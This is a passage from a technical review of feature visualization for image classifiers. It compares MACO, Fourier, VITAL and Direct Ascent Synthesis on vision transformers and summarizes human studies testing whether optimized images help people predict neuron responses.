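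The comparison also changes both the parametrization and the transformations. *VITAL* provides a cleaner test, because its Fourier baseline uses MACO's noise and crops and differs only in leaving the magnitudes free. The researchers were promoting their own method and had no obvious reason to favor either baseline. They made three 224×224-pixel images for every ImageNet class. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of images that the network under study assigns to the intended class, and CLIP is the percentage that a CLIP model assigns to it. Each cell gives MACO's result first, then Fourier's.

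| Network | Accuracy | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4 / 21.3 | 361 / 422 | 12.9 / 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 66.1 / 60.1 | 370 / 454 | 7.2 / 2.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2 / 15.5 | 419 / 410 | 9.3 / 4.9 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3 / 25.3 | 372 / 448 | 3.9 / 1.7 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9 / 17.0 | 281 / 332 | 17.5 / 10.3 |

MACO is ahead in 13 of the 15 comparisons, so fixing the magnitudes seems to help on most networks. But CLIP never recognizes more than 18 per cent of the MACO images, compared with 65 to 71 per cent of the real photographs. Every network except ConvNeXt-base also mislabels most of the images that were made for it. For example, ResNet50 classified a MACO image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. One likely reason for the wrong labels is that the network was given enlarged crops during the search but the whole image in the test, where everything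 appears smaller.

These scores don't always match human judgement. *VITAL* describes MACO images 1,024 pixels on a side as easier to read than the small ones, yet ResNet50's accuracy fell from 29 to 2 per cent.

The advantage also disappeared for neurons inside the network. For 90 neurons in ResNet50, the same researchers estimated how often an optimized image activates the neuron more strongly than one of the 50 photographs that activate it most. The estimates were 0.26 for MACO and 0.31 for Fourier. Values below 0.5 aren't surprising when the comparison is with such strongly activating photographs, but the estimates give no sign that fixing magnitudes helps with inner neurons.

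### What the crops and the noise contribute

Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's components one after another on FlexiViT. Each row of the table includes the removals in the rows above it for the same method. The full method's scores differ from those in the main comparison, so only differences within this table are meaningful.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
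| without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubles the logit, from 5.05 to 11.7, but makes the images less realistic on both measures. (The published table puts a minus sign before these changes in FID, although the FID rises.) Fel and colleagues conclude that there is a tradeoff between realism and the logit, since an image close to natural photographs need not maximize the logit.

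The last row for each method, which uses no transformations, shows the effect of fixing magnitudes alone. MACO has a slightly better plausibility score than Fourier there but a worse FID. Its logit is only 0.7 lower, so the constraint barely restricts the optimizer. Unnatural patterns depend on phase as well as magnitude, and MACO leaves phase free. Most of the realism evidently comes from the transformations, particularly the crops, and the comparison in *VITAL* suggests that fixing magnitudes improves the result further when transformations are used.

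### Predicting a network's response

To find out whether people can learn anything about a network from MACO images, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 participants online. Each trial showed the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and participants chose the version they thought would activate a class unit more. In one version, the square was in the position that lowered the activation most. In the other, it covered a different object or another part of the same object.

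In a pilot study with 42 people, the researchers placed the second square where it left the activation highest, which was often on the background. Even participants who saw no visualizations got 83 per cent right, so the researchers made the task harder.

Participants saw four optimized images for the unit, made with the Fourier method, with MACO, or with MACO and its transparency map. A control group saw none. Everyone completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes on each of VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. The researchers excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174.

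They reported the differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|
| MACO without map, against no images | 0.92 |
| MACO with map, against no images | 0.69 |
| MACO without map, against Fourier | 0.66 |
| MACO with map, against Fourier | 0.43 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The table also implies a difference of about 0.26 between Fourier and no images, but that difference is not significant. If someone without images had a 60 per cent chance of being right, Fourier images would raise it to 66 per cent, MACO with the map to 75 per cent, and MACO without the map to 79 per cent. The map didn't improve people's answers, though the difference between the two MACO groups wasn't significant either.

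The ViT was the hardest network to predict, by 0.49 compared with ResNet50 and 0.35 compared with VGG16. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the older method does not. Their analysis doesn't quite support this, because they chose a statistical model in which each method helps equally on all three networks. That model estimates MACO's average benefit, so it can't show how much MACO helps on the ViT. A model that let the benefit vary between networks fitted almost equally well.

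The units were also classes with everyday names, such as "broccoli", "hot dog" and "llama". A participant who recognizes broccoli in the visualization can look for the photograph with more broccoli, without learning anything about how this network detects it. Telling the control group the class name might have helped just as much. The study is good evidence that MACO images are easier to recognize, but weaker evidence that they explain the network.

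### Inverting activations and picturing concepts

MACO also works with other objectives. In feature inversion, the optimizer looks for an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph $x_0$:

$$L(x) = \operatorname{similarity}\big(f_\ell(x),\, f_\ell(x_0)\big)$$

where $f_\ell$ gives the activations of layer $\ell$. Whatever the network has discarded before that layer has no effect on the objective, so it need not reappear in the new image. Fel and colleagues did this for the layer before the class scores in a ViT. If something is missing from the result, though, the network isn't necessarily responsible. The optimizer may have failed to find it, or the average magnitudes may not allow it, since MACO doesn't use the photograph's own.

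Fel and colleagues also noticed phantom objects in some of a ViT's images, which they interpret as a sign that the network ignores hue. They think the effect arises because developers often alter training photographs to make networks less sensitive to changes in hue.

To visualize concepts, the MACO paper combines MACO with CRAFT, which finds directions in a layer. CRAFT collects the activations of many image crops in a table and factorizes it into two smaller tables of non-negative numbers. One contains the directions, or concepts, and the other records how strongly each crop expresses each concept. MACO then makes an image whose activations point along one of these directions.

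Fel and colleagues did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a ResNet50 and published the images on Serre Lab's *LENS Project* website. The site shows the ten most important concepts for each class, and clicking on a concept brings up crops of photographs that activate it. They included the crops to reduce confirmation bias. Someone who sees a dog's ear in an ambiguous image can check whether the photographs also contain ears.

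Other researchers have used MACO as a component of their own methods. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) selects the neurons that contribute to a prediction, adds up their activations, and uses MACO to make an image that maximizes the sum. The paper describes the fixed magnitudes as guaranteeing that the image stays within the distribution of natural images.

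### What a natural spectrum can hide

That description is too strong. MACO's starting image already has natural magnitudes, and it shows only clouds. The same is true of images from the stripped-down version of MACO, which had the worst FID in the FlexiViT table. DEEL more carefully calls the images natural "in the Fourier domain".

Fel and colleagues concede a more serious objection, that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation of the network. To reveal some features, including spurious ones, a visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, which would worsen its scores in their evaluation. Someone looking for a network's mistakes would particularly want to see such features.

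Fixing the magnitude can make regular stripes too faint to see. Suppose a unit responds to stripes that repeat every 14 pixels across a whole 224-pixel image. If magnitudes fall as $1/f$, this wave accounts for about 0.024 per cent of the image's variance. If the image's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the stripes vary by only about 0.004 either side of the mean, which is too little to notice. A photograph of a fence can have much stronger stripes because its magnitudes differ from the average.

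The optimizer can get around this by lining up the crests of neighbouring waves in one place. If 64 of them coincide, they add up to a swing of about 28 per cent, but only in a patch about 28 pixels wide. A researcher who saw this small striped patch might conclude that the unit detects a small striped object rather than a texture that fills the frame.

ImageNet's average magnitudes suit networks trained on similar pictures. For a network trained on X-rays or satellite images, a researcher should compute the average from that kind of image. Otherwise, the constraint will favour a balance of coarse and fine structure that was rare in the network's training data.

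Horama makes it easy to check for such effects, because its `maco` and `fourier` functions have the same default noise, crops and number of steps. If a pattern appears only with `fourier`, the fixed magnitudes may have suppressed it in MACO. The check works best on networks where the Fourier method still gives legible images. On a large ViT, the extra detail may be a real feature of the unit or the high-frequency noise that MACO was designed to remove, and comparing the two images isn't enough to tell which.

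## Large vision transformers: what fails and what has been tried

Researchers tend to call several different problems with vision transformers "failure." *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* makes the broadest claim, that the 2017 method fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations one applies. Its examples are a ViT and ResNet50V2, a 50-layer convolutional network. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues got noise from some parts of a ViT but readable images from others.

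The table lists the main reports. In a name such as ViT-L-16, the letter gives the model's size (B for base, L for large) and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. A self-attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each patch's vector. The dot product of one patch's query with another patch's key determines how much of the second patch's value goes into the first patch's output.

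| Network and unit | Recipe | Problem | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, class logits | Fourier, Lucid's transformations | too much fine detail | measured spectrum | Fel and colleagues |
| ResNet50V2, class logits | the same | unreadable | published example | Fel and colleagues |
| ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32, class logits | Fourier or MACO, with noise and crops | repeated patterns, often the wrong class | pictures, and accuracy of 17 to 44% | *VITAL* |
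| ViT-B/16, class logits | unscaled Fourier coefficients, transformations | right colours and textures, no clear outlines | pictures | Zhu and Cangelosi |
| ViT-B/16, keys, queries and values | pixels, a penalty, transformations | high-frequency noise at every depth | pictures | Ghiasi and colleagues |

The optimizer can excite the unit easily, but it does so with patterns that people can't read, so low activation doesn't seem to be the underlying problem. Transformations remove much of the activation along with those patterns. On FlexiViT, the Fourier method's logit was almost four times as high without transformations as with them.

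### Size, depth or architecture

Zhu and Cangelosi see a trend towards more abstract images in larger networks. They compared MobileNet (4.2 million parameters), InceptionV3 (23.9 million), ResNet50V2 (25.6 million) and ViT-B/16 (86 million) by eye. The largest network is also the only transformer, so this comparison can't separate size from architecture. VGG is a counterexample to the idea that size alone is responsible. Its usual versions have more than 130 million parameters, yet Fel and colleagues found no excess of fine detail in images made for it.

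They attribute the failures to depth rather than parameter count. DenseNet121 fits this explanation, because it has only about 8 million parameters but 121 layers, and CLIP recognized just 4.9 per cent of its Fourier images. But the deep networks (ResNets, DenseNet, ConvNeXt and ViTs) also all contain shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, while LeNet, VGG and GoogLeNet don't. We therefore can't determine from these comparisons whether depth or the shortcuts matter.

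The problem isn't specific to transformers. Averaging the six transferability scores in the MACO paper shows that other classifiers recognized 40 per cent of the Fourier images made for each of the two ViTs and 38 per cent of those made for ResNetV2. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1 per cent, so "failure" is a strong word for these images. *VITAL* found a similar problem in ResNet50. On a two-dimensional map of that network's activations, the Fourier images of five dog breeds fell on a single point, away from the photographs of all five.

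The averages differ once the magnitudes are fixed. With MACO, they are 91 per cent for ResNetV2, 81 for FlexiViT and 64 for the standard ViT. Transformers may therefore have an additional problem, but all six networks used as judges are convolutional and may more easily recognize images made for another convolutional network.

ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32 give a cleaner comparison because they have the same number of layers and almost the same number of parameters. CLIP recognized 1.7 per cent of the Fourier images made for ViT-L-16 and 10.3 per cent of those made for ViT-L-32, compared with 6.7 per cent for ResNet50. The CLIP model also uses 32-pixel patches, so it might recognize images made for the same grid more easily. But the Fréchet Inception Distance, which *VITAL* computes from ResNet50's activations, is also better for ViT-L-32. Patch size evidently affects how recognizable the images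 are, even between networks of similar size.

### The patch grid

A ViT with 16-pixel patches multiplies the colour values $x_p$ of each patch by the same learned matrix $W$. If $\delta_p$ is the gradient with respect to the resulting vector, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_p} = W^\top \delta_p$$

Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so the uneven overlap that produces checkerboards in strided convolutions doesn't arise. But the gradient can still change abruptly at patch boundaries. Neighbouring patches with similar $\delta_p$ receive nearly the same 16-pixel gradient tile, so the image develops a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels.

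Zhu and Cangelosi saw such a grid in adversarial examples. The changes that fooled ViT-B/16 formed a checkerboard, while those that fooled ResNet50V2 were less regular or showed no checkerboard. They suggest that the ViT's patches may be the cause. The comparison isn't quite even, because they allowed each pixel to change by 0.05 for the ViT and only 0.01 for the ResNet, then magnified the changes tenfold for display. Adversarially trained ViTs also gave images with visible squares, which supports their explanation.

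The patch grid stays fixed while the image moves, so random shifts should mostly remove its traces. The first shift in the 2017 recipe covers 33 pixel positions in each direction, or two full patches. The grid can therefore explain visible squares in images made with few transformations, but it hardly explains the full recipe's poor results.

Some units respond differently depending on where a pattern falls on the patch grid. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a feature in the first layer of a ViT that detects L-shaped corners, but only when they lie within a single patch. Jitter suppresses the grid pattern but also misrepresents such features. An 8-pixel corner fits inside a 16-pixel patch at only 81 of the 256 possible offsets, so random shifts would hide it from this feature in about two thirds of steps.

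Patch size may affect noise in another way. ViT-L-32 compresses the 3,072 values of each patch into 1,024 numbers. At least 2,048 independent ways of changing a patch therefore have no effect on the network, so the gradient never moves the image in those directions. ViT-L-16 maps 768 values to 1,024 numbers and may lose nothing. If the discarded directions are mostly fine detail, the optimizer can add less noise with ViT-L-32. This would explain why its images are more recognizable, but it is a conjecture.

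### Attention and gradients

Ghiasi and colleagues tested how much trained ViTs mix information between patches. For a feature in layer 5 of ViT-B/16, they took the photograph that activated it most, which shows a lizard on gravel. The feature responded in almost all the gravel patches and in none of the lizard patches. Other features behaved similarly until the last layer. This result weakens one possible explanation for why visualization fails on large ViTs, that an optimizer could excite a unit at one position with patterns scattered over the whole image because self-attention lets any patch affect any unit.

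They also ran the first 11 of the 12 layers without the extra vector that gathers information for classification, and inserted a constant in its place before the last layer. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.2 to 78.6 per cent. When they instead applied the final classifier, without retraining it, to the last layer's output for single patches, accuracy was still 75.8 per cent on average. The last layer evidently spreads the same information over all patches, much as a convolutional network averages over positions before it computes class logits. So a class logit depends on the whole image in both architectures. However, these tests used photographs, and an optimizer can exploit connections that photographs rarely activate.

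The same caution applies to Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that ResNets lost much of their accuracy when high frequencies were removed from photographs, while ViTs were fairly resilient. This is compatible with the excess of high frequencies in images optimized for a ViT, because a network can classify photographs well without fine detail and still respond strongly when an optimizer adds some.

Part of the problem may be that gradients become less informative in large ViTs. Zhu and Cangelosi believe this, but give no measurement. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides indirect evidence. It uses gradients to find the small set of internal features that accounts for a prediction, then measures how much of the prediction those features reproduce. Correcting the gradients by cutting some paths of the backward pass and rescaling others raised this score from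 74 to 94 per cent for a ViT and from 52 to 82 per cent for CLIP. The correction might also make visualizations clearer, but the paper doesn't use it to make images.

### What counts as a channel

A ViT has a close counterpart to a convolutional channel, because its linear layers apply the same weights to every patch. Ghiasi and colleagues take entry $i$ of every patch's vector in layer $l$ and maximize the sum over patches $p$:

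$$L(x) = \sum_p A_{l,p,i}(x)$$

Zhu and Cangelosi do essentially the same, so the ViT architecture doesn't rule out a channel objective. But it offers many candidates for $A$. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of a method for highlighting the important regions of a photograph, notes that a ViT has no single equivalent of a convolutional feature map. $A$ could be the patch vectors at any of several points in each layer, the attention maps, or individual attention heads. Two researchers who both visualize "channel 200 of layer 5" may therefore be studying different quantities.

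Ghiasi and colleagues note that shortcuts can also make visualizations of the same entry in different layers look alike. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, so entry 200 after layer 5 still contains what earlier layers added there. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found features that depend mainly on position, activating in particular rows, columns or patches. An optimized image can't show much about such a feature, because the image's content has little effect on its activation.

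### Units with several meanings

Ghiasi and colleagues hypothesize that crowding explains their results for keys, queries and values. ViT-B/16 has to fit a lot of information into vectors of 768 numbers, so each number may represent several unrelated things. The feed-forward layer, which processes each patch separately, expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, and compresses it again. Features read from the expanded vector after GELU gave much more readable images, as judged by eye.

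A second explanation fits the same observation. Attention uses queries $q$ and keys $k$ only through their dot products, and for any rotation $R$,

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q \cdot k$$

One could therefore rotate all the queries and keys of an attention head without changing what the network computes. The rotation would change what every entry means, so there is little reason to expect any single entry to have a clear meaning. The same is true of values, because the next linear layer can undo the rotation. GELU, by contrast, acts on each number separately, which ties the features after it to particular entries. Ghiasi and colleagues also published feed-forward visualizations for the smallest DeiT, a ViT variant whose feed-forward layers are only 768 wide. A width of 768 is therefore not an obstacle in itself, though a small network may have fewer features to store.

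There is better evidence that raw entries of the residual stream mix meanings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, raters judged 640 displays per layer, each showing photographs that strongly activate either a raw neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, without knowing which. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the autoencoder features easier to interpret in every layer. Convolutional networks have the same problem to some degree. *VITAL* shows a ResNet50 channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another that responds to both mattresses and racing cars.

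A plausible reason for poor images of inner units is that a single unit can have several meanings. This can't easily explain poor images of class logits, since training gives each logit a single label.

### The recipe of Ghiasi and colleagues

Ghiasi and colleagues optimized pixels from random noise for 400 steps with Adam. They used a weak total variation penalty, and at each step they averaged the objective over eight transformed copies of the image. Each copy received three random changes:

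1. A shift of up to 32 pixels in each direction.
2. A colour shift, which multiplies the image by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.7 and adds a random amount to red, green and blue.
3. Random noise on every pixel, with a standard deviation that falls from 0.5 to 0 over the run. (They call this Gaussian smoothing, but the formula adds noise and doesn't blur.)

The published formula adds the penalty to a quantity that the optimizer maximizes, which would reward noise. The code presumably subtracts it.

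The images show edges and textures in early layers, then parts of objects, then whole objects. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) also finds colours and patterns in early layers of ViTs and objects in late ones, which suggests that the visualizations reflect something real. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the recipe to 38 networks, including large versions of Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to windows. But they didn't visualize the ordinary ViT-L, or publish a score or user study of how readable the images are.

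Their CLIP results also show why it helps to add photographs to optimized images. One optimized image showed a crowd of people, but the photographs that most activated the feature showed repeated objects of various kinds. Someone who saw only the optimized image would probably have concluded that the feature detects crowds.

### Matching photographs: VITAL

*VITAL* optimizes an image to match the distribution of activations in 50 random photographs of a class, across several layers, instead of maximizing an activation. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 in the optimized image. The software sorts the channel's activations in each photograph and averages the sorted lists, which gives, say, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.8. It then assigns these averages as targets by rank, so 0.9 gets the target 0.8, 0.4 gets 0.1, and the other two get 0. The loss is the average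 squared difference between the activations and their targets.

This directly discourages repetition. If the pattern appeared at all four positions, the targets would push three of the activations down. The loss doesn't depend on position, so the pattern can still appear anywhere.

For ViT-L-16, the network assigned 99.8 per cent of the images to the intended class, and CLIP recognized 68 per cent of them, compared with 65 per cent of real photographs. For ViT-L-32, the figures were 90 and 56 per cent. Some classes still failed on ViT-L-32, including "scorpion" and "water snake", which didn't appear clearly.

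These scores are far higher than those of MACO or the Fourier method, but *VITAL* also starts with more information. It uses photographs to determine what a scorpion's activations look like, whereas the older methods use only the network. In a test on ResNet50, the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set. CLIP's recognition fell from 67 to 47 per cent, while ResNet50 still classified 99.9 per cent of the images correctly. The reference photographs thus affect what people see in the images but have little effect on how the network classifies them.

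A *VITAL* image is therefore closer to a summary of dataset examples than to the input that most activates a unit. If dumbbells always appear with arms in the photographs, the image will tend to include arms even if the logit doesn't depend on them. For inner neurons, *VITAL* reduces this problem by weighting each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the neuron. The published tests of inner neurons use ResNet50, so they don't show whether this works in a ViT.

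### Adding up resolutions: Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed the parametrization instead. They write the image as a sum of components $P_r$, each $r$ pixels on a side, from a single pixel up to full size:

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\!\left(\sum_{r=1}^{224} \operatorname{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

They optimize all the components at once so that CLIP's output for the image matches its output for a caption. Each step of plain gradient ascent uses 32 copies of the image with noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels.

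The full-size component can produce any image by itself, so this is a preconditioner, like Lucid's shared images. A rough calculation shows how it treats different waves. A wave that repeats $k$ times across the image fits only into components with $r \ge 2k$. If resizing simply copies values, each value in component $r$ covers $(224/r)^2$ pixels and collects the gradient from all of them. The wave's step is then proportional to

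$$\sum_{r=2k}^{224} \left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2$$

This is about 32,000 for a wave that crosses the image once, 3,500 for one that repeats every 32 pixels, 230 for one that repeats every 4 pixels and 1 for one that repeats every 2 pixels. For broad waves, the step falls roughly as one over frequency, as magnitudes do in photographs. Fort and Whitaker do find a natural spectrum in their images, but say they lack a complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns.

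In the paper's visual comparison, optimizing pixels alone gave noise. Adding transformations and two more CLIP models gave some structure, and adding multiple resolutions gave a coherent picture. Most of the images were made using three ViT-B/32 models together, although one is enough. The method works about as well on networks that aren't transformers. Some CLIP models gave particularly bad images for no obvious reason, so a method that works on one ViT may fail on another with a similar design.

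The method makes attractive pictures, but its objective isn't designed to explain the network. Fort and Whitaker subtract the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" because otherwise the caption tends to appear as text in the image. That text is evidence about what CLIP responds to, and the correction hides it. Fort and Whitaker also target only the final output and leave inner layers to future work.

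### Are transformations ever enough?

The evidence that no number of transformations is enough is limited. Fel and colleagues' benchmark used ten transformations from Lucid on class logits, and the paper doesn't show what happens as the number grows. Ghiasi and colleagues got readable inner features from ViT-B/16 with three other transformations, although their penalty may have helped.

Plug-In Inversion, an earlier method by Ghiasi, Kazemi and others, relies on random changes to the image. It is a better test because *VITAL* applied it to class logits of large ViTs. For ViT-L-32, CLIP recognized 38 per cent of the images made with Plug-In Inversion, compared with 18 per cent for MACO and 10 per cent for the Fourier method. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, CLIP recognized only 2 per cent of the Plug-In Inversion images. The choice of transformations therefore matters a lot, and the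 best choice for one network may be poor for another. The claim is reasonable for Lucid's list but too strong as a general statement.

Zhu and Cangelosi, who also relied on transformations, attribute their diffuse ViT images to global attention. A diffuse image may sometimes be accurate, since ViTs use backgrounds more than convolutional networks do. When Ghiasi and colleagues masked the main object, ViTs scored 28 to 34 per cent on a normalized accuracy measure, and convolutional networks scored 16 to 20 per cent. For inner units, Zhu and Cangelosi show only layers 1 to 5, so their results don't show whether the method works in the deeper half of the network.

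### What researchers use instead

Many researchers who study ViTs now skip optimization and show dataset examples. They keep the patches that activate a unit most and mark each patch's activation on the full photograph. To avoid units with several meanings, they often choose features from a sparse autoencoder. The version in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* turns a patch's vector $x$ into a longer list $z$ and tries to reconstruct $x$ from it:

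$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big) \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so only a few features describe each patch. This encourages each feature to represent one thing.

The researchers trained such autoencoders on the layers of a standard ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled 6,600 features by hand. Features in the early layers had seemed uninterpretable when viewed only through whole photographs, but became clear when the display also showed the patch that activated them most. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to name. Some responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points.

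Other recent studies use similar methods, and the Prisma toolkit (2025) supplies software for them. *SALVE* (2025) marks the regions of photographs that activate autoencoder features in ViT-B/16, such as a church building. Järve and Khajuria (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, track autoencoder features through training by comparing their activations. They find that features move between layers mostly early in training, and more often to earlier layers than to deeper ones. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) collects the image-text pairs that most activate each feature. It describes activations on the image part as still opaque and adds maps of where the network attends, but these don't show what the network detects there.

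With photographs, it is again unclear which part of the image the feature responds to. Looking at a single patch narrows the possibilities, but the rest of the photograph may have contributed to that patch's activation through attention. One check is to blank out everything outside the patch and see whether the feature still responds.

Researchers can also optimize an image for an autoencoder feature by treating the feature as a direction in the layer. They should maximize the feature's value before TopK, because a feature outside the top $k$ has zero activation and provides no gradient.

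## What tests show about the images as explanations

A visualization of a unit can clearly show a scorpion or a patch of fur and still be a poor guide to when the unit responds. Researchers test this by showing people a unit's visualizations and asking them to predict its response to new photographs. If the visualizations explain the unit, people should predict better with them than without them.

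### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiment on units inside a network. Each trial concerned one channel of GoogLeNet:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly.
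2. Two new photographs appear between them, one from the top of the channel's range of activations and one from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the photograph that activates the channel more and gives a confidence rating.

The reference images were either photographs or images optimized with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. The ten participants were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs, 82 per cent with optimized images, and close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing when they had no references. With photographs they were also more confident, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the optimized images.

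A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of references:

| References shown | Photographs | Optimized images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

People also scored higher with photographs than with optimized images in the two other arrangements. The size of the difference is less certain, because scores with optimized images were 82 per cent in the first experiment and 72 per cent in the second, though the arrangement was the same. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Scores were slightly higher for channels chosen because their images looked interpretable than for randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

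One objection is that the comparison favours photographs, since the test pictures are also strongly activating photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict how units respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but participants could have answered correctly for the wrong reason. If a unit responds to birds and its photographs all show birds on branches, a participant can match the branches. The original argument for optimization was that it removes this ambiguity, so a fair test of that argument needs a task that participants can't solve by matching the branches.

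### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that uses two copies of one photograph, each with a plain square covering a different place. One square is where it lowers a unit's activation most, and the other is where it leaves the activation highest. Participants try to pick the copy that activates the unit more. Someone who knows what causes the activation should see which square hides that cause.

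The experiment used GoogLeNet units from nine layers and involved 323 crowd workers, plus two of the researchers as experts. Each of the five conditions had fifty workers. Workers who saw no references were right 60 per cent of the time, and those who saw optimized images were right 67 or 68 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures). The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and each scored 66 or 67 per cent. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest.

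The two experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the workers' scores. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could get about 63 per cent right by always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible.

The photographs thus lost the lead they had in the earlier task. A likely reason is that matching branches helps people choose between two different photographs, but doesn't help them find which part of a single photograph matters. Optimized images didn't take the lead either, although they should have if they isolate causes better than photographs do.

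But the test can't detect small advantages. Each square was 90 pixels wide and covered 16 per cent of a 224-pixel image. A square that size may hide both a dog's eye and its snout, so knowing which of the two matters wouldn't help. MACO's human study used a similar task for class outputs but had no group that saw photographs.

### Newer and larger networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and there were reasons to hope that later networks would be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so there is less need for one unit to represent several things. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like those of people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.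 The nine included ViTs, CLIP models and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses for 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

People scored about 80 per cent on all nine networks with photographs as references, and lower on every network with optimized images. Neither more parameters nor more training data made units easier to interpret, and ConvNeXt and the ViT did worse than GoogLeNet.

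Part of the decline for optimized images may come from the method. The researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but most other settings had been developed for GoogLeNet. They also chose not to use Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure for ViTs because they found one of its steps hard to justify. The scores for photographs don't depend on these choices, and they don't improve with scale either.

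Optimized images of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave significantly better scores than those of the ordinary one, as its clearer visualizations would suggest. Photographs were still far more useful than either set of optimized images.

The researchers then made the task harder for units in ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. They replaced the most and least activating test photographs with ones with slightly less extreme activations. At the upper end, these came from around the 99th percentile, so they still activated the unit more strongly than about 99 per cent of the collection. People's scores fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimized images. People evidently learn about a unit's most extreme responses from both kinds of reference image, and much less about the rest.

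### Guessing by elimination

People can sometimes solve the two-photograph task without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating references all show plain corn fields and one test picture does too, they can choose the other. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by keeping the weakly activating photographs and replacing the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent, but participants scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

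The difference affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the ViT 80 per cent. But the ViT scored about 26 percentage points above its new baseline, compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

Elimination probably doesn't explain why photographs work better than optimized images. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, photographs worked better even when participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

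Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others in which there is no wrong picture to rule out. Participants saw a feature's MACO image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it responds in those photographs. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 participants and six ViTs, with features taken from sparse autoencoders.

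| Network | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

A location score of 50 means the click landed on a point with average activation. The four lower networks are general-purpose models, and all four scored below the ViT-B trained on labels, which is about the same size. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images with captions. Confidence was a poor guide to the scores, since participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for location and agreement.

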